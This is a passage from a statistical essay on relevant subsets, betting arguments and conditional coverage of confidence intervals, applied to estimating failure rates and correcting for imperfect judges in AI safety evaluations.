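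When she bets with him, her profit is q − γ. Either way, it is the gap between the nominal level and the coverage on the samples she selects.

Paula doesn't know the true value, so she needs a plan that is profitable whatever that value is. This is much harder than finding samples on which the interval does badly for some true values. For example, she could bet only when one exact data set occurs. The interval for those data either contains the true value or doesn't, so its conditional coverage is 100% or zero, but she can't tell which.

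Let θ be the true value, CI the interval, and C a set of possible results that Paula selects in advance. P with the subscript θ means the probability when θ is the truth. Buehler called the difference between the conditional coverage on C and the nominal level the bias of C. The set C is a *relevant subset* with negative bias if there is a fixed amount ε > 0 such that

P_θ(θ ∈ CI | C) ≤ γ − ε for every θ.

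It is a relevant subset with positive bias if

P_θ(θ ∈ CI | C) ≥ γ + ε for every θ.

Negative bias means the intervals are right less often than Peter says, and positive bias means more often. A *semirelevant subset* has bias in the same direction for every θ, but the bias may be arbitrarily close to zero for some values of θ. Paula still makes a profit on a semirelevant subset, but she has no guaranteed minimum profit per bet.

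A recognisable subset need not be relevant in this sense. On samples with 114 disguised prompts, coverage is poor for the invented model but normal for a model that fails equally often on both kinds of prompt, because the prompt mix then makes no difference. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) describes a similar case in a problem about combining measurements. A scientist can easily recognise experiments whose measurements disagree by more than some amount, but the simplest subsets of this kind have adequate coverage for at least some true values. An approximate calculation finds a relevant subset only by combining experiments with extremely small and extremely large values of the same statistic.

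Economists and physicists both use Buehler's idea. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, call their version of the test "bet-proofness". They apply it to problems in which a method with correct coverage can produce an extremely short or empty interval. Paula would always win a bet against an empty interval, because it can't contain the true value. Cousins applies the game to upper limits on physical quantities that can't be negative.

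### Two draws from three neighbouring integers

*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The true value θ is an unknown integer. Peter makes two independent draws, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. His interval runs from the smaller draw to the larger.

There are nine equally likely pairs:

| The two draws | Number of pairs | Does the interval contain θ? |
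|---|---|---|
| Both θ − 1, or both θ + 1 | 2 | No |
| Both θ | 1 | Yes |
| One apart | 4 | Yes |
| Two apart | 2 | Yes |

The interval contains θ in seven of the nine cases, so its coverage is 7/9, or about 78%, for every θ. But if the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, because only 4 is within one of both numbers. The interval from 3 to 5 is then certain to contain θ, and 78% confidence is far too low. If the draws are 3 and 4, θ is one of those two numbers, so the interval is again certain to contain it. If both draws are 3, the interval is only the number 3, although θ could also be 2 or 4.

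Conditional coverage is therefore 1 when the draws differ and 1/3 when they agree, whatever the value of θ, so both groups are relevant subsets. Paula should bet against Peter when the draws agree, for an average profit of 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9 per bet, and with him when they differ, for an average profit of 1 − 7/9 = 2/9 per bet.

The two biases cancel over all samples, because the draws agree a third of the time and differ two-thirds of the time:

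⅓ × (−4/9) + ⅔ × (2/9) = 0.

The same must happen for any method whose coverage is exactly γ, because if coverage is below γ in one group of samples, it must be above γ across the rest.

Peter can protect himself by stating 100% confidence when the draws differ and 33% when they agree. Or, when both draws are 3, he can widen his interval to run from 2 to 4 and state 100%. He keeps his long-run guarantee either way. *Conditional As-If Analyses in Randomized Experiments* (2020) proves more generally, for randomised experiments, that a method with at least the nominal coverage within every group of possible results also has at least that coverage overall, because overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage within each group.

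In Buehler's game, Paula profits only on average and may lose any particular bet. Pawitan and colleagues wanted a stronger reason to reject the 7/9, so they added a market of well-informed traders. Suppose both draws are 3 and Peter will pay 7/9 for a ticket worth 1 if his interval is right. The traders notice that the draws agree, so they sell the same ticket for 1/3. Paula buys one from them, sells it to Peter and keeps 4/9 whatever θ turns out to be. This guaranteed profit is called a Dutch Book. The argument depends on a market that rarely exists for the results of scientific tests, whereas Buehler's long-run version needs only a method that people use repeatedly.

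### Cox's two instruments

The distance between the two integers is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9, whatever the value of θ, so by itself it gives no information about θ. But it does determine how informative the pair is. Fisher called such a feature an *ancillary statistic*. Ancillary statistics are a natural place to look for relevant subsets, though Basu showed that they can lead to unreasonable reference sets.

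The best-known example comes from *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). Cox described it with two populations, but many statisticians now describe it with two measuring instruments. A scientist tosses a coin to decide which instrument to use, and knows which one she has used. Each instrument gives a reading x that is normally distributed around the true value θ, with standard deviation σ₁ for the first instrument and a much smaller σ₂ for the second.

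She wants to test whether θ is zero or a positive number about as large as σ₁, and she accepts a 5% chance of a false finding. The obvious rule is to conclude that θ is positive if x is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation of the instrument in hand. Cox pointed out that a different rule is more likely to detect a positive value:

- with the imprecise instrument, conclude that θ is positive if x > 1.28σ₁;
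- with the precise instrument, conclude that θ is positive if x > 5σ₂.

The chance of a false finding is about 10% with the imprecise instrument and almost zero with the precise one, for an average of 5%. If σ₁ = 10, σ₂ = 1 and the true value is 10, Cox's rule detects it about 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the obvious rule. The precise instrument would detect a value this large even with a very strict threshold. The scientist can therefore allow almost all the permitted false findings on the imprecise instrument, where a lower threshold makes detection more likely.

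The matching confidence statement is that θ lies above x − 1.28σ₁ if the reading came from the imprecise instrument, or above x − 5σ₂ if it came from the precise one. This statement is right 95% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time with the imprecise instrument, whatever the true value of θ. Readings from the imprecise instrument are therefore a negatively biased relevant subset, and we can identify them from the result of the coin toss.

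Cox accepted that the more powerful rule is "in order" for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, though he doubted that it was sensible to want those properties. For someone who wants to learn from the data in hand, he wrote, the rule is "surely no good". A scientist's imprecise reading is no more accurate because the coin might have landed the other way. Cox concluded that she should calculate probabilities only over samples that resemble hers in every respect that does not help to distinguish one value of θ from another. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who tosses a coin to choose between 50 and 5,000 prompts should use the interval for the number she actually ran.

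### Fisher's claim about Student's t

No ancillary statistic identifies a subset so conveniently in the problem that Fisher used as his main illustration. A scientist has n measurements from a normal population and knows neither its mean μ nor its standard deviation σ. The standard interval for the mean is

x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's distribution. Fisher believed that this interval met both of his conditions, full use of the data and no prior knowledge. In a 1955 letter to the statistician George Barnard, he wrote that the absence of a recognisable subset "can scarcely be disputed". Barnard remained sceptical. Zabell concludes from the letter that Fisher was relying on intuition and had no proof.

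Buehler and Feddersen's 1963 counterexample uses two measurements and a 50% interval. Here t = 1, so the interval runs from the smaller measurement to the larger. It contains μ if the measurements fall on opposite sides of μ, which happens half the time. Buehler and Feddersen found a set of samples on which the coverage is at least 51.8%, whatever the values of μ and σ.

Their set consists of samples whose mean is close to zero compared with the distance between the two measurements. *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967) used a better cut-off and got a much larger effect. Brown's subset contains the samples in which x̄ is no further from zero than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times half the distance between the measurements. The pair 1 and 3 qualifies, because the mean is 2 and half the distance is 1, but the pair 9 and 11 does not, because the mean is 10 and half the distance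 is still 1. On this subset, the 50% interval has coverage of at least two-thirds.

The figure is easy to check when μ = 0. The interval then contains zero in half of all samples, and all of those samples are in Brown's subset. The subset makes up three-quarters of all samples, so its coverage is ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. Brown proved that the coverage is no lower for any other mean. He also proved that positively biased relevant subsets exist at every confidence level and for every sample size of two or more. For a 95% interval from two measurements, he found such a subset with coverage of at least 97.4%.

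Fisher was therefore wrong, but the intervals in Brown's subset are right more often than the scientist says. The interesting question for someone worried about false confidence is what happens in the remaining samples. If the subset makes up a share w of all samples and has bias b, the bias in the rest must be

−b · w/(1 − w).

When μ = 0, none of the intervals from the remaining quarter of the samples contain μ. But when μ is five standard deviations from zero, fewer than 1% of samples fall in the subset, and coverage among the rest is between 49% and 50%. This coverage approaches 50% as μ moves further from zero. The remaining samples are therefore a semirelevant subset with negative bias, but not a relevant one.

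Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Students t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, proved that no choice of samples gives a fixed shortfall. If Paula bets only against Student's intervals, no plan can guarantee her a fixed minimum profit per bet for all values of μ and σ. Robinson described both Student's method and Fisher's disputed solution to the Behrens–Fisher problem as conservative.

Student's 50% interval is right at least two-thirds of the time on Brown's subset, but some statisticians thought results like this mattered little. Brown doubted that they would lead to any new method of practical use, or that any reasonable test for this problem could avoid similar behaviour. Fraser (1977), in *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example*, objected to judging confidence by betting strategies at all. He proposed a "balanced" version of the game in which someone using Buehler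 and Feddersen's strategy faces large losses. Changing the betting rules does not change how often the interval is right on Brown's subset.

### Why Robinson settled on negative bias

A strict follower of Fisher might reject any method that has a semirelevant subset. According to Casella, Robinson thought this went too far because it would rule out Student's interval and most other methods with guaranteed coverage. Robinson judged a ban on relevant subsets with negative bias to be "about right", and Cousins says most of the specialists eventually agreed.

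Part of the reason is that the two kinds of bias have different consequences. A scientist who states 95% confidence is being more cautious than she needs to be if the bias is positive, and is claiming too much if it is negative. This matters especially in a safety test, where an upper limit that is too low may lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model. Casella warns that positive bias can matter too. For example, an unnecessarily high upper limit might keep a useful and safe model off the market.

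A semirelevant subset gives Paula no minimum profit, so she may be winning a trivial amount. The definition of a relevant subset sets a fixed minimum, ε, but ε may be small. Someone deciding whether to use a method therefore also needs to know how far its coverage falls on the subset and how often the subset occurs.

Selective use of a method can also create a subset with too little coverage. Casella describes a result by Richard Olshen about Scheffé's method, which gives intervals for many comparisons between group averages at once. Scientists often use it after a preliminary test finds that the averages differ. Olshen showed in 1973 that coverage among experiments where the test finds a difference is at most the nominal level, whatever the true averages. Scheffé disputed the criticism in 1977.

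Some problems require no compromise. Suppose the size and shape of the measurement errors are known, and only their centre θ is unknown. Robinson showed that an interval of fixed width around a single measurement has no semirelevant subsets in this case. Buehler (1977), in *On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models*, proved that with any number of measurements, the natural intervals have no relevant subsets with either positive or negative bias if the errors have a finite mean. Student's interval can have relevant subsets with positive bias because the scientist must also estimate σ.

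### The argument from a prior

Nobody could check every set of results that Paula might choose, but Bayesian statistics offers a shortcut. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. A prior is *proper* if its probabilities add up to one. If even one proper prior gives every possible interval a posterior probability of at least γ, no subset can have coverage below γ for every true value.

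The proof of this uses a hypothetical simulation with many runs. Each run draws a true value θ from the prior π, then draws data x from an experiment with that true value. M is the share of runs in which x falls in Paula's subset C, and H is the share of runs in which x falls in C and the interval also contains θ.

First, sort the runs by true value. If coverage on C is below γ for every θ, fewer than a share γ of the C runs are correct for each true value. Adding over all true values gives

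H = ∫ P_θ(θ ∈ CI and x ∈ C) π(θ) dθ < γ ∫ P_θ(x ∈ C) π(θ) dθ = γM.

Now sort the same runs by their data. Among runs with the same x, the true values follow the posterior distribution, so the interval is correct in at least a share γ of them. Adding over all the data sets in C gives

H ≥ γM.

The two statements cannot both be true, so there is no such subset. The proof rules out both relevant and semirelevant subsets with negative bias. If every interval has a posterior probability of exactly γ, the same reasoning also rules out positive bias. Cousins credits this result to David Wallace (1959).

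Peter can use the proof without believing the prior, or even accepting Bayesian statistics, because the proof requires only that a suitable prior exists.

No suitable prior exists for the integer example. If both draws are 3, the data are equally probable under θ = 2, 3 and 4. For 3 to have a posterior probability of at least 7/9, its prior probability must therefore be at least 3.5 times that of 2 and 4 combined. But both draws could also have been 4, so the prior probability of 4 must be at least 3.5 times that of 3 and 5 combined. Each of 3 and 4 would then need to be at least 3.5 times as probable as the other. The same conflict arises for every pair of neighbouring integers.

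The argument depends on the prior being proper. Statisticians often use improper priors, such as one that gives equal weight to every number from minus infinity to infinity. The total weight is then infinite, and M may be infinite too, so the two inequalities no longer have to conflict. Some improper priors fail badly. For example, if x is a single normal measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior's weight grows in proportion to e^θ, the posterior is centred on x + 1. The interval x + 1 ± 1.96 then has a posterior probability of 95%, but it contains the true value only 83% of the time, whatever that value is, so Paula can win by betting against every interval.

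Other improper priors behave much better because proper priors can approximate them closely. In the 1977 proof, Buehler averages over true values from −R to R and then lets R grow. The errors at the two ends stay bounded, so they become negligible relative to the total if the total grows without limit. This approximation can rule out a fixed shortfall ε, but it may not rule out one that shrinks towards zero. Robinson also treats Student's interval as a limit of Bayesian intervals, so the proof rules out relevant subsets with negative bias but not semirelevant ones.

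A suitable prior is a sufficient condition, but in 1992 Casella described the search for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient as still open. Bayesian intervals from proper priors do not in general have guaranteed coverage for every true value, which is Neyman's criterion, so a scientist who wants both that guarantee and protection against failure on a subset has to check for each.

### Confidence from the full likelihood

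Pawitan and colleagues wanted to obtain this protection without asking anyone to choose a prior. Their method starts with a statistic T, calculated from the data, and the confidence limits that it gives at every level. Together these limits spread a total confidence of one over the possible values of θ. If t is the observed value of T, the confidence density is

c(θ) = ∂P_θ(T ≥ t)/∂θ.

They divide this by the likelihood of t, which is the probability (or probability density) of t viewed as a function of θ. The result is an "implied prior", c₀(θ). They then multiply the implied prior by the likelihood of the whole data set y:

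full confidence density ∝ c₀(θ) · L(θ; y).

In the integer example, the implied prior is constant. If both draws are 3, the full confidence is one-third for each of 2, 3 and 4. If the draws are 3 and 5, it is 1 for 4. Paula found the same numbers by looking at the distance between the draws.

According to their main theorem, intervals that always contain a share γ of the full confidence have no relevant subsets in either direction. The theorem has four conditions:

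- T varies continuously, and each of its quantiles increases strictly with θ.
- The implied prior is positive, with a finite total over any bounded range of θ.
- The logarithm of the implied prior is uniformly continuous in the data.
- The ends of the interval stay within bounds as long as the data do.

The share γ is an amount of confidence and need not equal the coverage. The two are equal if T contains all the information in the data about θ. If T doesn't, a suitable ancillary statistic may supply the missing information, and γ is then the coverage among samples with the same value of that statistic.

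The proof has a serious gap. It is meant to work for any prior that satisfies the last three conditions, whether or not it is the implied one. The prior proportional to e^θ satisfies all three, but its 95% intervals have only 83% coverage. The mistaken step assumes that if we divide a relevant subset into small pieces, at least one piece must also be relevant. The integer example shows why this assumption fails. Pairs that agree form a relevant subset, but for the single pair (3, 3) the interval is right if θ = 3 and wrong if θ is 2 or 4.

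This doesn't refute the theorem, because the implied prior for a normal measurement is constant. Buehler's 1977 proof covers that case and many others in which only the centre of the error distribution is unknown. For other problems, the theorem needs a new proof.

The theorem of Pawitan and colleagues does not cover Student's interval, which places no limit on σ. This is consistent with Brown's discovery of relevant subsets for that interval. The theorem also requires continuous data, so it does not cover counts of failures in a safety test. The argument from a proper prior has no such restriction and applies directly to these counts.

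## Does an interval based only on the number of failures pass this test?

A test of 200 prompts has 201 possible failure counts, from 0 to 200. If the evaluator's interval depends only on the count, and Paula sees only the count, her betting plan is a list of counts on which to bet. For the Wald interval, which Anthropic appears to use, she needs only one count on her list.

### The Wald interval and a test with no failures

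When a test finds no failures, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero. If Paula bets against the interval each time, she wins whenever the true failure rate is above zero. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the chance of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

At this failure rate, the Wald interval contains the true rate in 99.9% of samples with at least one failure and in none of the samples without failures, so its overall coverage is 63%. Buehler's game is meant for methods whose overall coverage is correct, and the Wald interval fails that more basic test before Paula places any bets.

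Strictly speaking, "no failures" isn't a relevant subset if a model can have a failure rate of exactly zero, because the interval always contains the true rate for that model. Cousins discusses the same technicality in physics. A single true value with 100% coverage is enough to stop a subset from meeting Buehler's definition, but Cousins did not think this made the intervals any more trustworthy. It doesn't make them more trustworthy here either, since nobody runs a safety test on the assumption that the model is perfect.

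Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the common intervals on small simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald formula.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, both contained it close to 95% of the time, even in the smallest evaluations.

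The Wald interval's coverage would be lower than 92.5% in most safety tests, because that figure is an average over all true rates, and only about one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%, where many safety results lie. The simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. When they used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small tests, which is safer than being too narrow.

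### Why the Clopper–Pearson interval passes

The argument from a proper prior shows that Paula has no winning plan against an interval if some proper prior gives the interval at least 95% posterior probability for every possible number of failures. The uniform prior does this for the Clopper–Pearson interval, so she has no winning plan against it.

To see why, suppose a computer picks the failure rate p uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then picks a score for each of the n prompts in the same way. The model fails on a prompt if the prompt's score is below p. It therefore fails on each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, as the binomial model requires. If there are x failures, exactly x scores are below p, so p is the (x + 1)th smallest of the n + 1 numbers picked. The posterior for p is therefore the distribution of the (x + 1)th smallest number.

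The Clopper–Pearson limits have a similar description. At least x of n random numbers fall below L exactly when the xth smallest does, and L is the value at which this has probability 2.5%. In the same way, the (x + 1)th smallest of n random numbers has a 2.5% chance of being above U. Statisticians call distributions of this kind beta distributions:

- the lower limit L is the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1);
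- the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1);
- the upper limit U is the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

If we add one more random number to a set of n, the (x + 1)th smallest of the larger set is at least the xth smallest of the original set and at most the original (x + 1)th smallest. The posterior therefore lies between the other two distributions. It gives at most 2.5% probability to values below L and at most 2.5% to values above U, which leaves at least 95% for the interval. If there are no failures, L is zero and no probability lies below it. Similarly, if every prompt fails, U is one and no probability lies above it.

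Therefore, for any list of failure counts, the interval's coverage among samples with those counts is at least 95% for at least one failure rate. For 62 failures in 200, the posterior probability that the failure rate lies in the interval is about 96%.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for jailbreak tests and describes it as following from a uniform prior. For 75 successes in 150 attempts, the paper gives an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The description is nearly right, but the central 95% of the posterior under a uniform prior is slightly narrower, from 42.1% to 57.9%.

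The Clopper–Pearson interval has to be wider to provide this guarantee. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, its coverage is 98.2%, against Wald's 63%. Because of the extra width, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The proof does not quite cover the Wilson interval, because its posterior probability under a uniform prior is sometimes slightly below 95%. The shortfall is too small for Paula to count on a worthwhile profit.

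### What zero failures supports

An evaluator who finds no failures usually wants an upper limit. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the failure rate at which a run of n safe responses would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 prompts the limit is 0.99%, close to 3/n, which is a good approximation for any large test without failures. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on 300 harmful election requests is therefore good evidence against a failure rate above 1% on requests of that kind, if the 300 are a random sample of them. A model with a failure rate of 0.2% would also get through 300 prompts without a failure 55% of the time, so the score is poor evidence against a rate that low.

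Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If a model has no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3.0% with 100 prompts and 0.6% with 500. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. If users sent a million such requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand unsafe responses.

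The one-sided limit is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results. Suppose she uses the one-sided limit if there are no failures and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise. With 300 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, her coverage is about 94%, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds, though the shortfall is small in this case.

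Paula can't exploit the one-sided limit if the evaluator uses it consistently. When there are no failures in 300, the statement "below 0.99%" is right only if the model's failure rate is lower than that, and Paula doesn't know whether it is.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has made no errors. Let d be the judge's detection rate, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If the model's failure rate is p, the judge will on average flag a share

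q = d·p + f·(1 − p)

of all responses. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(d − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the judge detects 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the true failure rate is 1%, the judge will flag 5.85% of responses, and about 85% of those flags will be false alarms. The flagged share is higher than the true failure rate when that rate is below one-third, and lower when it is above one-third.

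Now suppose this judge flags 5 responses out of 200, or 2.5%. The corrected estimate is

(2.5% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = −2.9%.

This is impossible as a failure rate. It arises because even a perfectly safe model would receive an average of 10 false alarms in 200 responses, and this model happened to receive fewer than 10 flags. The one-sided 95% Wald limit for the flagged share is 4.3%, which the correction turns into an upper limit of −0.8%. The evaluator would then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below −0.8%, which is false for every model.

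An exact limit has the same problem as the Wald formula. For 5 flags in 200, the exact one-sided limit for the flagged share is about 5.2%, so the corrected limit is 0.2%. With four flags or fewer, the corrected limit is negative. A perfectly safe model produces four flags or fewer 2.6% of the time, which is within the 5% that the method allows, so overall coverage is still at least 95%. But among samples with five flags or fewer, the limit is right at most about 60% of the time, whatever the true failure rate, so Paula has found a relevant subset with a large negative bias.

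The limit of 0.2% is probably more dangerous than the negative one, because it looks believable. Even with a perfect judge, finding no failures in 200 responses would support an upper limit of 1.5%. A worse judge shouldn't produce a much lower limit from the same number of prompts.

The earlier proof fails here because it gave equal weight to every flagged share from 0% to 100%, but with this judge the long-run share must be between 5% and 90%. Under any prior limited to that range, an interval entirely below 5% has a posterior probability of zero.

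### The same problem in physics

Physicists met this problem when they tried to measure quantities that can't be negative, such as the mass of a neutrino. In the version Cousins analyses, the true value μ is at least 0, and the measurement x has a normal error with a known standard deviation σ. The standard 95% upper limit is x + 1.64σ, and its coverage is exactly 95% for every μ. If μ is small, x will often be negative. When x is below −1.64σ, the upper limit is negative too, so Paula wins every bet she makes against it.

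She can also bet on less extreme results, for example by betting against the limit whenever x is below zero. Coverage among negative measurements is highest when μ = 0. Half of all measurements are then negative, and the limit is wrong for the lowest 5% of all measurements, which are a tenth of the negative ones. Coverage among negative measurements is therefore at most 90%, so she wins at least twice as many bets as she needs to break even.

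Some physicists adjusted the limit by replacing a negative x with zero, so that the limit could never fall below 1.64σ. Another method was to replace a negative limit with zero, though Cousins did not know whether anyone had published a limit of zero. Cousins argues that such changes avoid meeting Buehler's definition only by giving some true values 100% coverage, and that they don't fix the underlying fault.

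The remedy that Cousins prefers is one he developed with Gary Feldman. For each possible true value, the physicist ranks the measurements by a likelihood ratio:

(probability of the measurement under this value) ÷ (its probability under the best-fitting value that is physically possible).

She accepts measurements in order, from the highest ratio down, until they make up 95% of the probability. The interval contains every true value for which the actual measurement was accepted. If the measurement is negative, the best-fitting possible value is zero, so the interval always contains zero and is never empty. Its coverage is exactly 95% in the physics problem. The drawback is that the physicist can no longer always report only an upper limit, because a large measurement gives an interval whose lower end is above zero. Cousins had found no semirelevant subsets for this method but did not prove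 that there are none.

Another option is to put a uniform prior on the true value over its possible range and report the 95th percentile of the posterior as the upper limit. For a failure rate between 0% and 100%, this prior is proper, so the limit always passes Buehler's test. In the physics problem, the limit's coverage is above 95%.

The methods give very different answers for 5 flags in 200:

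| Method | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Wald limit for the flagged share, then corrected | −0.8% |
| Exact limit for the flagged share, then corrected | 0.2% |
| Feldman–Cousins interval, which starts at 0% | 1.5% |
| Uniform prior on the failure rate | 2.6% |

Either of the last two would be reasonable in a safety report. Researchers working on AI judges often use a simpler fix, which is to set impossible values to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. The corrected estimate is set to zero whenever the judge's rate is below its estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. This may be acceptable for an estimate, but if an evaluator does the same to both ends of an interval, she again gets the single point zero, as she did with the Wald interval.

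All four limits in the table treat the judge's error rates as known exactly. In practice an evaluator estimates them from responses that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. If people have labelled m₀ safe responses and m₁ unsafe ones, the standard error of the corrected estimate is approximately

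√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·d(1 − d)/m₁ ] ÷ (d − f).

With 100 labelled responses of each kind, the Wald limit in the example rises from −0.8% to about 1.9%. Most of the increase comes from the false-positive rate, so an evaluator who expects few failures should label mostly safe responses. Lee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly to improve coverage, and they too cut limits off at 0% and 100%.

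### Judges that err more on some attacks

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates in the test are the same as in the labelled responses. If the false-positive rate is 8% on the attacks in the test but the evaluator uses 5%, a perfectly safe model will have a corrected failure rate of about 3.5%. Running more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error.

This can happen even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the expected success rates according to the judge are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of other responses for the first system, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

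*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found large differences of this kind. Its dataset contains 6,642 human-labelled responses from four models under five kinds of attack. The study tested several judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack. One widely used judge was right as little as 45% of the time on plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but up to 58% of the time on plain requests to a larger Gemma model.

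These alarming figures don't describe the judges' accuracy on a whole safety test. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the dataset leaves out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The labels show how often the first judge's flags were correct, but not its false-positive rate or how many harmful responses it missed. Even the share of correct flags is unclear, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total when they are 22%.

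The study tested an attack called Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this case, and succeeds if the judge flags any one response. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts is 63%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

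In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack and scores the responses. They scored the same responses from three models with Garak's own judges, which mostly search for set phrases, and with a language model. The two sets of scores differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. They measured accuracy against a second language model, which agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200. By that standard, Garak's judges were right 72% of the time overall but only 2% of the time on attacks that try to get the model to support false claims. The language-model judge was right 89% of the time overall, though Garak's judges did better in four categories.

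Erez and colleagues concluded that judge error depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model under test, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the model matters a lot. Erez and colleagues based their conclusion on margins of error that were about the same for all three models. But they calculated each margin from the judge's accuracy in an attack category. If they pooled the three models to get that accuracy, the margins would match automatically, so the similar margins are weak evidence that the model doesn't matter.

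*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives clearer evidence on this point, though from a test of knowledge rather than safety. The paper measures a judge's quality by d − f, the number the correction divides by. When d − f is small, any mistake about the error rates changes the result a lot. For one judge of biology answers, d − f was 0.38 with one model and 0.09 with another, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. An evaluator should therefore check the judge separately for each model and each type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend.

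### What Paula would need to know

In the judge example, Paula won because she knew the false-positive rate as well as the number of failures. With a perfect judge, knowing only the number of failures gives her no winning plan against the Clopper–Pearson interval. Under the binomial model, seeing which prompts failed doesn't help her either. If all prompts are alike, every arrangement of 62 failures among 200 prompts is equally likely, whatever the failure rate, so the arrangement tells her nothing more about that rate. She could therefore beat the interval only by using information that the binomial model leaves out, such as a label showing which prompts were disguised as fiction.

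## What changes when some prompts are visibly harder than others?

Suppose Paula can now see which prompts are disguised and which are plain. Half the prompts in the invented population are disguised, and the model fails on 60% of those and 2% of the plain ones. Before the model answers any of the 200 sampled prompts, she can count the disguised ones and decide whether to bet against the 95% interval.

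### The number of disguised prompts

Let H be the number of disguised prompts in the sample. Its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.1. Its distribution depends only on the population's prompt mix, which the evaluator knows, and is the same whatever the model's failure rate. H by itself therefore gives no information about that rate. It is an ancillary statistic, like the coin toss that chose between Cox's two instruments.

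Sundberg (2001), in *Ancillarity and conditional inference for ML and interval estimates*, distinguishes a weak and a strict sense of "ancillary". A statistic is ancillary in the weak sense if its distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. The strict sense also requires it to be part of the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about that quantity. Here that summary consists of the number of failures on disguised prompts, the number of failures on plain prompts, and H, so H is ancillary in both senses.

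Cox's coin changed how much the readings varied. H mainly changes where the failure count is centred. A sample with H disguised prompts produces on average

0.02 × (200 − H) + 0.60 × H = 4 + 0.58H

failures, which is 62 if H is 100, about 54 if H is 86 and about 70 if H is 114. The Wilson interval contains the true 31% only if the evaluator counts between 50 and 74 failures. With 114 disguised prompts, five more failures than average are enough to make the interval wrong.

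### From the prompt mix to coverage

The same calculation works for any two kinds of prompt. Let w be the population's share of hard prompts, p₁ the failure rate on hard prompts and p₀ the failure rate on easy ones. Two numbers determine the effect on coverage. One is d (no longer the judge's detection rate), which measures how many standard deviations H is from its expected value:

d = (H − nw) / √( nw(1 − w) ).

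The other is r², the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between the two kinds of prompt. If a failure scores one and a pass scores zero, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), and

r² = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)² / ( p(1 − p) ).

In the invented population, the total variance is 0.2139. The difference between disguised and plain prompts accounts for 0.0841 of this, and variation among prompts of the same kind accounts for the other 0.1298. So r² is 0.39 and r is 0.63. r² would be zero if the model failed equally often on both kinds, and one if it always failed on one kind and never on the other.

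Now standardise the error in the failure count:

Z = (X − np) / √( np(1 − p) ).

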